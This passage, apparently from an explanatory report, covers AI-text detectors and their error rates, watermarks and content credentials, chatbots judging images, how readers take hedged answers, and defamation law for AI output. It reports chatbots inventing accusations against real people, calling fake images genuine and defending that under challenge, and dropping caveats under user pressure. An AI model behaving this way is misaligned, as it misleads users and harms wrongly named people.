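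A rule against stylometry wouldn't prevent this harm, since the method of Lermen and colleagues relies mainly on what people say rather than how they say it. Developers would also struggle to block the method because it combines ordinary tasks: summarising a profile, searching for similar ones and ranking the results. The researchers doubt that model providers can reliably recognise when someone has combined these tasks to unmask a person. An assistant can still respond appropriately when the request is plain. If a user asks it to find out who is behind a living person's anonymous blog, it should usually decline to name anyone. If the user says the blogger is threatening them, it can explain how to preserve the posts and report them to the platform or the police. It can also help the blogger by pointing out which details in a draft would let a stranger work out who wrote it.

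### Why a detector's flags can be wrong half the time

Schools more often want to know whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Several companies sell detectors, which are programs trained on large collections of human and AI text to label new documents. Suppose a detector correctly flags 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones, and a school runs 1,000 essays through it.

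| | 10% of essays are AI-written | 2% of essays are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 100 | 20 |
| Flagged correctly | 90 | 18 |
| Other essays | 900 | 980 |
| Flagged wrongly | 18 | about 20 |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 48% |

A flag has a likelihood ratio of 45 in both columns. But where AI-written essays are rare, honest students so outnumber cheaters that even a small error rate produces as many false flags as correct ones. To judge how likely it is that a flagged student cheated, a teacher therefore needs both the detector's accuracy and an estimate of how common AI-written essays are in her class, but such an estimate may not exist.

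### How often current detectors are wrong

The best commercial detectors now wrongly flag far fewer than 2% of human texts. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) ran 5,000 human-written research abstracts through a detector called Pangram, which flagged one, or 0.02%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as 0.11%. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a newer version of Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period.

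Pangram misses AI-written text much more often than it wrongly flags human writing. In the study of abstracts, researchers also had language models rewrite human work. Pangram labelled 26.5% of the rewritten abstracts in the social sciences as fully human, and 45.2% of those in the health sciences. These figures varied greatly with the version of the language model, so they may change whenever students switch to a new one. In the study of web pages, researchers also tested the newer version of Pangram on a multilingual benchmark. It caught 71% of the AI-written texts that weren't in English, about twice as many as an open detector.

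At these error rates, if 20 of the school's 1,000 essays were AI-written and Pangram missed a third of them, it would catch about 13 and wrongly flag, on average, 0.2 of the other 980. About 98% of its flags would be right, or 92% if the true rate of false flags were 0.11%. But if half the students had used AI, about a quarter of the essays it didn't flag would still be AI-written.

These figures come from abstracts and web pages, so it would be rash to apply them to a particular student's homework. The closest evidence comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), which examined university application essays written before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and its competitor GPTZero rarely labelled those essays "AI". But both detectors also have a "mixed" label. When the researchers counted that label as evidence of AI use and also accepted GPTZero's low-confidence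 verdicts, GPTZero's false flags increased about tenfold. A school that treats every label except "human" as an accusation can therefore expect many more false flags than its supplier advertises.

Pangram claims 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text and GPTZero claims 99.76% average accuracy, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). Independent tests can produce results almost as good when each text is wholly human or wholly AI-written. Neither detector made a mistake in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), although its 200 human texts were too few to rule out a false-flag rate of 1%. The abstracts that Pangram missed were human work that a model had rewritten. Such text is harder to classify and probably common in schools. A student who wrote her own draft and asked a chatbot to correct the grammar may also have followed the rules. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing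 Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) examines the same problem in academic publishing, where it is hard to tell permitted polishing from forbidden writing.

Detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 500 news articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI-written and 500 that it had labelled human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 of the 1,000 articles, and GPTZero labelled 108 of those human. Nobody knew who had written the articles, so the comparison can't show which detector was right. In a test of seven detectors, *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked Pangram first and found that another, Originality.ai, caught more AI text but also flagged more human text. If one detector wrongly flags a human text,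 a second detector like Originality.ai may wrongly flag it too.

### Asking a model "Did you write this?"

A teacher without a detector may paste the essay into ChatGPT and ask whether ChatGPT wrote it. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested whether models could recognize their own writing among texts by ten models. Each model had written one text in ten, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time. Most scored lower than that, and did worse on longer texts. They rarely said "yes", even when the text was their own. When the researchers asked them which of the ten models had written a text, their answers were close to random.

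Other results are more mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research in which some models recognised their own text more often than chance, and became very good at it after special training. But another team found no consistent ability, because the models chose whichever answer they rated best.

A model may also react to its own writing without being able to report it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models predict what comes next with more certainty after reading their own text than after reading another model's. The difference shrank but didn't disappear when the researchers told the models to write as a pirate or a scientist. Researchers can measure this difference from the probabilities a model assigns to each word, but a teacher who sees only the model's answer can't.

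An assistant usually has no access to the student's conversations, so when a teacher asks "Did you write this?", the accurate reply is that it doesn't know. Even a perfectly reliable "no" would be of limited use, since it would rule out only one model.

### Watermarks and signed records

Developers can make their products' output easier to recognise by marking it as it is generated. Google's SynthID is a watermark, a pattern that people can't see but a matching detector can find. In a picture, it consists of tiny changes to the pixels, and NewsGuard notes that Google designed it to survive cropping. In text, the pattern is in the choice of words.

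A simplified text watermark shows how that is possible. A language model usually has several suitable words to choose from at each step. A secret key divides the possible words into two halves, differently each time, and the program makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one of them, the favoured half. Ordinary text takes about 50% of its words from the favoured half by chance. Suppose watermarked text takes 60%. In 1,000 words, that means 600 instead of the expected 500, a difference that chance alone would almost never produce. In 50 words, it means 30 instead of 25, which often happens by chance. A student can also weaken the pattern by rewording the text.

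Content credentials are signed records of how a file was made or edited. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the standard for them. A camera or program that follows the standard attaches a record to each file, calculates a short code from the content, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can then check that the signature is genuine and that the file still matches the code. If someone alters the content afterwards without adding to the record, the check fails.

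A valid mark is strong evidence because an ordinary picture is very unlikely to contain one by accident, but it proves only part of what a user may want to know. A SynthID mark shows that an AI tool produced or edited the file, though the edit may only have brightened a real photograph. A camera's signature shows that the camera took the picture, but the scene may have been staged.

Finding no mark is only weak evidence that AI wasn't used. Many AI tools don't add one, a screenshot doesn't keep the signed record, and a detector for one company's watermark won't find another's. Suppose that 40% of AI-generated pictures carry a mark that a user's tool can find, and that the tool wrongly reports a mark in 1 of every 10,000 other pictures. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 4,000, and a negative result has a ratio of 0.6.

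The starting probability might come from Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), which reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of what the charity checks. From 25%, a positive result would raise the probability that a picture is AI-generated to more than 99.9%, while a negative result would lower it only to 17%. But 25% is too high a starting probability for a friend's holiday photograph, because fact-checkers choose material that already looks doubtful.

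The user also has to be sure that the tool ran. In January, The Intercept (2026) asked Google's Gemini chatbot about a picture released by the White House, and Gemini reported technical markers of Google's AI. When reporters repeated the request and named SynthID, Gemini didn't mention the tool and called the picture "an authentic photograph". In July, Lead Stories (2026) gave Gemini real and AI-generated pictures and videos in different orders, and found that it confused the results when one conversation contained several files. An assistant that reports a watermark check should therefore say which tool it used, on which file, and what the tool returned. If it didn't run a check, it should say so.

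### Chatbots as judges of pictures

Without such a check, a chatbot has to judge a picture by its appearance and by what it can find online. Reporters at Full Fact began testing how well this works in February 2026. Just before publishing each fact check, they asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutrally worded question about the claim. They recorded 39 major errors in five months.

One question concerned a picture of a wrecked cabin window on a Ryanair plane. A passenger really had been partly sucked out of a broken window on 10 July, but the picture was fake. Most of the models that the reporters asked called it real, even though the file contained conclusive evidence that it wasn't. Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane after passenger was nearly sucked out* explains that it had a SynthID watermark showing that someone had made it with OpenAI's tools. The picture also showed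 a destroyed window frame and glass on the seats, which genuine photographs of the damage didn't.

In another case, ChatGPT and one of the Gemini models dated a video from Glasgow to October 2024, and ChatGPT also placed it in Tel Aviv. Some chatbots corrected their answers within days, often citing Full Fact's own article, while others kept giving wrong ones. The corrections suggest that the models depended on finding a published answer, which people don't have in the first hours after a picture appears.

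The 39 errors can't be converted to an error rate without the number of questions. Even a rate would apply only to the kind of claim that fact-checkers investigate, and would probably overstate how often chatbots err on everyday pictures. Full Fact discloses that it has received funding from Google, whose models were among those it tested.

Other tests found similar mistakes. NewsGuard asked ChatGPT about a video claiming that phones in Britain now came with a digital identity card installed. ChatGPT replied that the video didn't appear to be AI-generated, but someone had made it with Sora, a video generator from OpenAI, which also makes ChatGPT. Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025) describe a chatbot that failed to recognise a fabricated photograph of a Filipino politician as fake, even though it had generated the picture itself. After a stabbing on a train at Huntingdon in England, Grok called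 an AI-generated image of the scene genuine and defended that answer when a user objected. It eventually admitted the mistake to someone else.

Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, writing for Columbia Journalism Review, found that chatbots also often make mistakes about real photographs. They gave seven chatbots ten pictures by professional news photographers and asked whether each was real, who took it, and where and when. A real picture with the wrong date can mislead people as badly as a fake, so saying that a picture is real only partly answers a question about its provenance.

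Chatbots have done better with false stories than with false pictures. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test run with NewsGuard, used 30 questions based on false claims promoted by China, Iran and Russia, and found that chatbots did "surprisingly well". This is probably in part because a model can search for a written claim and find articles that refute it. The claims were also up to eight months old, whereas Full Fact asked its questions before its own refutation existed.

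### A teacher's question

A teacher who pastes in an essay and asks "Did an AI write this?" usually hasn't included the student's earlier work or an estimate of how many classmates use AI. The assistant isn't a tested detector, so any percentage it gave would have no basis. If the teacher has a detector's result and its error rates, the assistant can work through the arithmetic with her. In the example where 10% of essays are AI-written, a flagged essay has an 83% chance of being AI-written. That is below the 95% needed to justify an accusation when a false one does nineteen times as much harm as a correct one does good.

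The teacher also has an option that the administrator at the second hospital lacks, which is to ask the suspect. A conversation about the essay costs little and gives an honest student the chance to clear things up before anyone makes an accusation. An assistant might answer:

> I can't tell from the text whether your student or an AI wrote this essay. I also can't tell whether I wrote it, because I can't see other people's conversations. If a detector flagged it, you could check whether the label was "AI" or only "mixed", and how often that detector wrongly flags student essays. Even a flag from a reliable detector isn't enough to accuse someone. If nothing flagged it, that doesn't show that the student worked alone. The document's version history, notes and earlier drafts would tell you more. You could also ask the student how they reached the main argument and why they chose these sources.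 Your rules may allow some help, such as grammar correction. If you tell me what the assignment was, I can suggest questions that someone who wrote the essay should be able to answer.

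## Whether readers take a hedged answer as hedged

An answer with that many qualifications helps the teacher only if she takes them in, and the same is true of the hospital answer and its reader. People who want assistants to give probabilities assume that a user who reads "about 72%" will remember that group A may be innocent, while people who want assistants to decline expect the user to remember only "group A". They disagree about how readers behave, so experiments can help settle the question, although none of those described below involved asking who was behind a cyber attack.

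### What "serious possibility" meant

In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, as Sherman Kent (1964) recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability*, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds that meant. Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the wording, had been thinking of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

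Those two figures lead to very different decisions under the earlier rule for acting on a name. Careless reading can't explain the gap, because the people who disagreed had worked on the estimate themselves.

Kent drew up a table that tied five expressions to percentages, much as the official scales do now. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that the table made language falsely precise, and he stopped trying to get everyone to use it. In a companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other expressions. On this evidence, "probably group A" is a safer phrase than "group A may have been involved".

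Kent also saw a problem with low probabilities. If an event has a 30% chance and would matter a great deal, calling it "unlikely" will probably sound more dismissive than the writer intends. Readers could overlook the hospital analyst's 20% for "someone else" in the same way.

### Whether a printed number helps

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the American scale on 924 members of the public. Each person read eight statements from US intelligence reports, such as one predicting that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse, and gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writers had in mind. Some people saw only the words, while others could also see the official range in brackets beside the word, in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, or in a table behind a link.

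The researchers scored how much each reader's range overlapped with the official one. If a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 percentage points they covered together, or 53%.

| Where the official range appeared | Average overlap | Best guesses inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
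| In a box under the mouse pointer | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets beside the word | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people who could open the table or the box did so even once, so an assistant should put the number next to the word, because a link to a glossary will do little. But the brackets made the test easy, since readers could copy the printed range, and nearly a fifth of best guesses still fell outside it. The experiment also didn't check what people remembered later or what they would have done.

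Readers took "likely" to mean 73% on average, very close to the analyst's figure for group A, but their best guesses typically varied by about 13 points. Two readers could therefore make different decisions without realising they had understood the word differently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of this research, reports that individuals mostly interpret a word consistently but differ widely from each other.

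Readers' best guesses for "unlikely" varied even more, by about 21 points. A number is therefore most useful for the probability given to "someone else".

The wording of a hedge also affects which outcome readers think about. As Teigen (2022) explains in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "it is possible" makes people think about an event happening, while "it is doubtful" makes them think about it not happening. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as endorsed one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", even though a separate group had given the two phrases the same probability. If there is a 72% chance that group A did it, "Group A probably did it" and "It is not certain that group A did it" are both true, but a reader may be more willing to act on the first.

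### Questions and denials about a named person

Readers may think worse of a person as soon as they see the name next to an accusation, and a printed number can't prevent that. In experiments published in 1981, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed people newspaper headlines containing an accusation ("Bob Talbert Linked with Mafia"), a question ("Is Bob Talbert Linked with Mafia?"), a denial or a neutral statement. According to the summary in *There was not, they did not*, a later study of how people remember denials, readers thought worse of people in the questions and denials than of people in the neutral headlines, and both forms could do as much damage as the accusation.

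Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, proposed that questions influence listeners because listeners know people usually have grounds for what they ask, and so treat the question itself as evidence. A user could reason the same way about an assistant that writes, "I can't say whether the dismissed technician did it," and may wonder why it brought him up. An assistant that declines to name a private person as the person responsible should therefore not mention him at all unless the user already has.

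The result for denials may not be a reason to avoid clearing people like Christi Hill, the former officer whom Grok wrongly named. The headline experiment compared a denial with no mention of the accusation, but thousands of people had already seen the accusation against Hill by the time users asked about her. "She left the police in 2024" also gives readers a reason to reject the charge, unlike the headline "Not Linked with Mafia".

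Baum, Rabovsky and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of words such as "allegedly" in *Clear judgments based on unclear evidence*. In their first experiment, 32 people learned the faces of 64 strangers while hearing a sentence about each. For example, some heard that a man had bullied his apprentice, while others heard only that people believed he had. Later they saw the faces again and judged each person as negative or neutral. They chose "negative" for 95% of the strangers accused outright, 93% of those accused with a qualifier, and 7% of those described neutrally. Ratings of how likable the strangers looked followed the same pattern, at 1.82, 1.84 and 3.38 out of 5. A second experiment with 24 people had similar results.

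But the qualifiers in these experiments were weak. When a separate group rated how trustworthy the first experiment's sentences were, the plain accusations averaged 6.7 out of 11 and the qualified ones 5.7. Readers who find an accusation only slightly less believable have little reason to think better of the accused. The experiments are good evidence that adding "allegedly" doesn't protect the accused, but they don't show that readers would also ignore "a 5% chance".

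A more explicit warning may work better. In the first experiment of *The influence of fake news on face-trait learning*, people judged faces paired with good news as more trustworthy than faces paired with bad news. When the headlines were tagged as disputed, the difference was no longer significant. But in *Emotional news affects social judgments independent of perceived media credibility*, headlines changed people's opinions of a person even when those people distrusted the outlet. An assistant that relays an accusation should therefore state any dispute in a separate sentence, such as "The police have not confirmed this", and not rely on an adverb or on the outlet's reputation.

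An implied accusation can be harder to correct than an open one. Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation* describes an experiment in which some people read that a man was a suspect, while others read an account that only implied his guilt. A later correction had more effect on those who had read the open accusation. If an assistant hints at "someone with a grudge who knew the network", the user may never connect a later correction with the suspicion she formed herself.

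All this research concerns individual people, often presented with a face. It therefore supports leaving out the technician much more strongly than leaving out group A, which is only a label.

### How people read a language model's hedges

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examines whether readers can tell when a model is unsure. The researchers showed 301 people answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. They compared these estimates with the probabilities the models assigned internally, which readers couldn't see.

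Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated the accuracy of the answers. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would rate the right answer higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 75–78% for the models' internal probabilities and 50% for guessing.

In a second experiment, the researchers made the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' estimates rose with each step and with the length of the explanation, even though longer explanations didn't help readers distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A paragraph about group A's history could therefore partly offset a hedge without adding any evidence about the hospital.

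The researchers then kept only the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal probability. Readers' estimates became more accurate, but their own answers did not. Most knew too little about the questions to improve on a doubtful answer, and across the multiple-choice experiments they went along with the model 82% of the time. The administrator at the second hospital may likewise be unable to improve on a doubtful answer unless the assistant also tells her what to check. Being asked for a probability also gave the readers in these experiments a reason to notice the hedges.

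Evidence is mixed on whether people rely less on hedged answers. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that people relied heavily on models' answers whether or not the wording expressed certainty. But *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites two experiments, from 2024 and 2025, in which people relied on a model less when it sounded less confident.

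Whether a hedge helps depends partly on where it appears. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people read the record of a puzzle game in which one player, the Worker, reported on placing a piece. They then judged whether the Worker had placed it correctly.

| Worker's message | Average rating of correctness (0–100) | How much higher people rated right moves than wrong ones |
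|---|---|---|
| Generic | 77.6 | −0.1 |
| Described the move | 67.3 | 16.8 |
| Hedged | 56.1 | 27.7 |
| Self-hedged | 61.5 | 8.8 |

The hedged messages did about as well as letting people see the board, which gave a difference of 26.6. The self-hedged messages made the Worker sound just as unsure but were much less useful for spotting mistakes. That result is tentative because only 42 of the 210 participants saw those messages. The description of the move helped without making the Worker sound any less confident. In the hospital case, the equivalent would be to state the evidence, so that a user who knows the loader is on sale can see the weakness herself.

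Users can also distrust a figure if they don't know where it came from. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested different ways of marking doubt in a model's answer. One participant complained, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined". Others noticed that the stated certainty didn't always match the quality of the answers, and some trusted the AI anyway.

The strongest new evidence for declining to answer comes from Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI would nearly always get wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could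 consult it.

In the experiment that also measured confidence, access to AI raised confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%. Financial incentives made only a modest difference. In another experiment, participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question. Those with AI declined to answer 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it.

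If the same thing happens with attribution, a hospital board that would have said "we don't know yet" may stop saying so once an assistant has supplied a name. But the experiments compared having AI advice with having none, so they can't show whether a hedged answer would have done less damage than an unhedged one, or whether an AI that said "I don't know" would have encouraged people to say it too.

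### When the user presses for a name

A careful first answer is little use if the assistant abandons it when the user objects. Intelligence analysts have long faced this kind of pressure. Kent writes that when they told officials something was impossible to estimate, some replied, "Why can't you; what are you paid for, anyway?" Others flattered the analysts as experts and threatened to ask people who knew far less.

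The analysts usually gave in, but they called the result "assumptions for planning", gave ranges instead of single figures and explained the limits of the evidence. They printed a warning in red on one set of tables not to use the figures without the accompanying cautions, in case someone separated the tables from the text.

An assistant can do much the same. If the administrator writes, "I know you can't be sure, just give me your best guess," it can answer, "Group A, at about 72%, but that depends mainly on one tool." She has asked for a shorter answer and hasn't supplied any evidence, so the probability shouldn't change.

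It is harder to respond well when the user proposes a suspect, as in "Was it the technician they fired?" Swann and colleagues argued that people who answer leading questions can mislead listeners because they are trying to cooperate with the questioner. An assistant that is trying to be helpful might likewise list reasons why a dismissed technician could have done it. Unless the user knows something, her suggestion is as probable if he is innocent as if he is guilty, and has a likelihood ratio of 1. A better reply would be:

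> I have no evidence that connects him to the breach. Being dismissed isn't evidence that he did it. If you have login records or anything else that made you think of him, what do they show?

Models may drop their caveats when users press for a definite answer. Zhou and colleagues examined human ratings that developers use to train models, and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. A model trained on such ratings may learn that people prefer answers without caveats. This finding suggests a possible cause, but doesn't show how often models drop caveats when a user insists. To measure that, a developer could ask for an attribution, then demand a best guess or propose a suspect, and check whether the model changed the probability it gave. Any change would be a failure, because the user had added no evidence.

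### Three ways to write the hospital answer

The same estimate can open with the name:

> Group A probably carried out the breach (about 72%). My confidence is low because the estimate depends mainly on one malware loader that other attackers could have obtained.

It can open with the uncertainty:

> The evidence is weak because it consists mainly of one malware loader that other attackers could have obtained, so my confidence in any answer is low. Group A probably carried out the breach (about 72%).

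Or it can give a number for every suspect:

> I put the chances at about 72% for group A, 20% for someone else and 8% for group B. My confidence is low because the estimate depends mainly on one malware loader that other attackers could have obtained.

Each of these versions puts the number beside the word or the name, describes the evidence and is short. The experiments support all three features.

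These studies give little guidance on whether the hedge should come before or after the answer. Steyvers and colleagues always put it at the start, so they couldn't compare positions. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) compared disclaimers placed before and after a paragraph of advice in a survey of 52 people, and found no significant difference in how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, nearly as high as the 3.26 from those who saw one before the advice, so the question can't have measured influence well. The disclaimers were also standard ones, such as "This is general information, not medical advice", which contain no information about the case at hand.

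Without better evidence, the assistant can decide on practical grounds whether to open with the name or the uncertainty. A busy administrator may copy only one sentence into a message to her colleagues. Opening with the name works well for her because that sentence already contains "probably" and the number, although it leaves out that confidence is low. Opening with the uncertainty protects a reader who stops early, but someone looking for a name will skip to the end and copy that.

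The list is useful because it makes the 20% for "someone else" hard to miss, though none of these experiments tested whether readers remember that share. It also introduces group B, which the user might not have considered. This does little harm when group B is only a label, but if the list named three employees, the headline experiments suggest that merely appearing on it could harm each of them, so the assistant shouldn't use this format for private people.

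Researchers could compare the three versions by giving each to a different group of people and asking them to pass the answer to a colleague in one sentence. A day later, the researchers could ask who carried out the breach and how likely that was. If most people wrote "group A did it" whichever version they had read, the advocates of declining would be right about readers, and better wording wouldn't solve the problem.

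## What defamation law says about names, hedges and disclaimers

Defamation is the publication of a false statement that harms someone's reputation, and the rules differ between countries and between American states. When an accusation is hedged, judges have to decide what readers take from it. They ask how a reasonable reader would have understood the words rather than running experiments, and the answer can determine whether a wrongly accused person wins anything.

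### What a claimant has to show

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a case about Google's AI products, the Delaware judge Adams (2026) lists five elements of defamation. The statement must be defamatory, the defendant must have published it to a third party, it must refer to the claimant, the third party must understand that it is defamatory, and it must cause injury. Publishing here means communicating the statement to at least one other person, so a chatbot's answer to a single user may count. For certain grave accusations, Delaware doesn't require proof of a specific financial loss.

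In England, the Defamation Act 2013 also requires claimants to show that the statement has caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation, which for a business means serious financial loss. According to the media-law blog Inforrm, a claimant would struggle to show this if only one person saw the statement and didn't believe it.

In England, a defamation defendant who relies on truth must prove that the accusation is true. In the United States, the claimant usually has to prove that it is false, at least on matters of public concern. If the evidence can't show who broke into the hospital, the side with the burden of proof loses on that point, so a claim over the same accusation could succeed in England and fail in the United States.

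Under US and English law, living people and companies can sue for defamation, but governments generally can't. In Derbyshire County Council v Times Newspapers (1993), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a local council couldn't sue for libel because the threat of such suits would discourage criticism of public bodies. The FSB is therefore unlikely to sue, although an officer could sue personally if an assistant named them. An unidentified hacking group is even less likely to sue, because its members would have to identify themselves and claim that being blamed for another break-in had damaged their reputation.

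The legal risk therefore comes mostly from answers about companies and about people such as the dismissed technician, a student or Maria. For individuals, this roughly matches the scoring rule for naming, in which the penalty for a wrong name is largest when the suspect is a private person.

### Negligence and "actual malice"

American claimants also have to show that the defendant was at fault. A private person usually has to prove at least negligence, meaning that the defendant didn't take reasonable care to find out whether the statement was true. A public figure, such as a politician or a well-known broadcaster, has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term doesn't refer to spite. The US Supreme Court introduced the standard in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), and later explained that a defendant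 who merely failed to check wasn't reckless unless they had serious doubts about the truth.

Adams notes that when the defendant is a company, the claimant must prove the state of mind of the people there who were responsible for the publication. This is difficult with a chatbot, because no employee reads an answer before the user does. Claimants therefore try to show that they complained, that the staff responsible learned of the false statement, and that the AI kept repeating it.

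Under English law, a claimant doesn't have to prove fault. But the defendant can argue that the statement was on a matter of public interest and that they reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest.

### What a hedge does

Suppose the evidence about the hospital pointed to a company instead of group A. Calderwick, an invented firm, tests its clients' security by breaking into their networks with permission. Researchers have reported finding the loader in Calderwick's earlier tests. The analyst gives Calderwick the same 72% she gave group A.

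Adding "in my opinion" to an accusation against Calderwick wouldn't make it safe. In Milkovich v. Lorain Journal (1990), a newspaper columnist had implied that a school wrestling coach lied under oath. The US Supreme Court refused to give opinions a blanket exemption from libel law. It reasoned that calling someone a liar "in my opinion" can do as much damage as calling him a liar outright, because both imply that the speaker knows facts supporting the charge. Stating those facts may not protect the speaker if they are wrong or incomplete, but lower courts have generally protected a conclusion when the speaker states the facts behind it fully and accurately, because readers can then judge it for themselves.

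English judges first decide what the words mean. In Chase v News Group Newspapers (2002), the Court of Appeal described three levels of accusation. A defendant must prove the level the words convey.

| Meaning | An example about Calderwick | What the defendant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | "Calderwick broke into the hospital." | Calderwick did it. |
| Reasonable grounds to suspect | "There is good reason to suspect Calderwick." | Facts that objectively justified suspicion, usually including something Calderwick did. |
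| Grounds to investigate | "Someone should check whether Calderwick was involved." | Facts that justified an inquiry. |

In England, a hedge can therefore help the defendant by lowering the accusation to a level that the defendant may be able to prove. But the judge looks at the whole answer, so one "probably" may not be enough if the rest of the paragraph treats Calderwick as the culprit.

The answer that names the most likely culprit reads, "Calderwick most likely carried out the breach. The attackers used a malware loader that researchers have reported in Calderwick's earlier tests." An English judge could read this as an accusation of guilt or as a statement of strong suspicion. If it means guilt, the assistant's developer would have to prove that Calderwick did it. Civil courts require only that something be more likely than not, but a judge wouldn't accept the 72% figure just because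 it is above 50%. The figure depends on a guess about how many other attackers have the loader, and Calderwick could challenge it with staff records and logs. In an American court, mentioning the loader helps, but the answer omits that others could have obtained it. Under Milkovich, an opinion can be actionable if the stated basis for it is incomplete.

The answer that gives probabilities is easier to defend. In its full form it states the evidence and the assumption behind the conclusion, so an American court would have good reason to treat the conclusion as an opinion with a disclosed basis. An English court would probably find the second level of meaning, and might also consider the defence of honest opinion. That defence covers an opinion that indicates its basis and that an honest person could have held on the facts.

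The figure "about 72%" creates a different risk because it suggests that someone or something calculated it. If the model did no calculation, a claimant could argue that the answer implied a factual basis that didn't exist.

An answer that declines to name anyone gives Calderwick nothing to sue over, unless its description identifies the company anyway.

### Repeating someone else's accusation

Attributing an accusation to someone else offers less legal protection than it might seem to. Under the repetition rule, writing "A security firm says that Calderwick did it" puts the writer in much the same legal position as writing "Calderwick did it". An English defendant must prove that the accusation is true, not just that the security firm made it. American courts start from a similar rule.

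The law makes an exception for reports of official proceedings, so that people can learn what courts and governments are doing. English law gives complete protection to fair, accurate and prompt reports of public court hearings, and more limited protection to fair summaries of official notices. Most American states have a similar privilege. For example, an assistant could accurately report that the 2018 complaint accuses Park Jin Hyok, or that police have charged Calderwick.

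The privilege covers only accurate reports. It wouldn't apply if the assistant wrote that police had charged Calderwick when they were only investigating it. It also wouldn't cover an invented report, such as Grok's claim that CNN had identified Charlie Kirk's killer.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Defamation lawsuits over AI have mostly been about facts that a model allegedly made up. In the first to reach a full decision on the merits in the United States, the journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT wrote that the radio host Mark Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, was accused of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* and other accounts describe the three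 independent grounds for her ruling.

Cason held that the answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position couldn't have taken it as stating "actual facts". The warnings supported this conclusion. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't access the internet and that its knowledge ended at a certain date, and OpenAI's terms of use contained further disclaimers. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, adds that Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce fiction. He knew within 90 minutes that this answer was fiction.

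Walters also failed to prove fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful company in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would make mistakes, but Cason replied that this would make a developer liable for every error, however much care it took. As a public figure, Walters also needed to prove actual malice, but he didn't challenge an expert's evidence that OpenAI had worked hard to reduce errors.

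Finally, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. He couldn't get punitive damages either, because he hadn't first asked OpenAI for a retraction.

The case is a weak guide to how far a warning protects an answer given to an ordinary user. Riehl was unusually sceptical and had seen specific warnings during the same conversation, including one that explained why ChatGPT couldn't have read the document he asked about. The administrator at the second hospital might see only small print saying that AI can make mistakes. Inforrm suggests that courts may find it harder to assume such scepticism as people trust AI more. The ruling also came from a trial court in Georgia, so it doesn't bind judges elsewhere.

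### Starbuck v. Google

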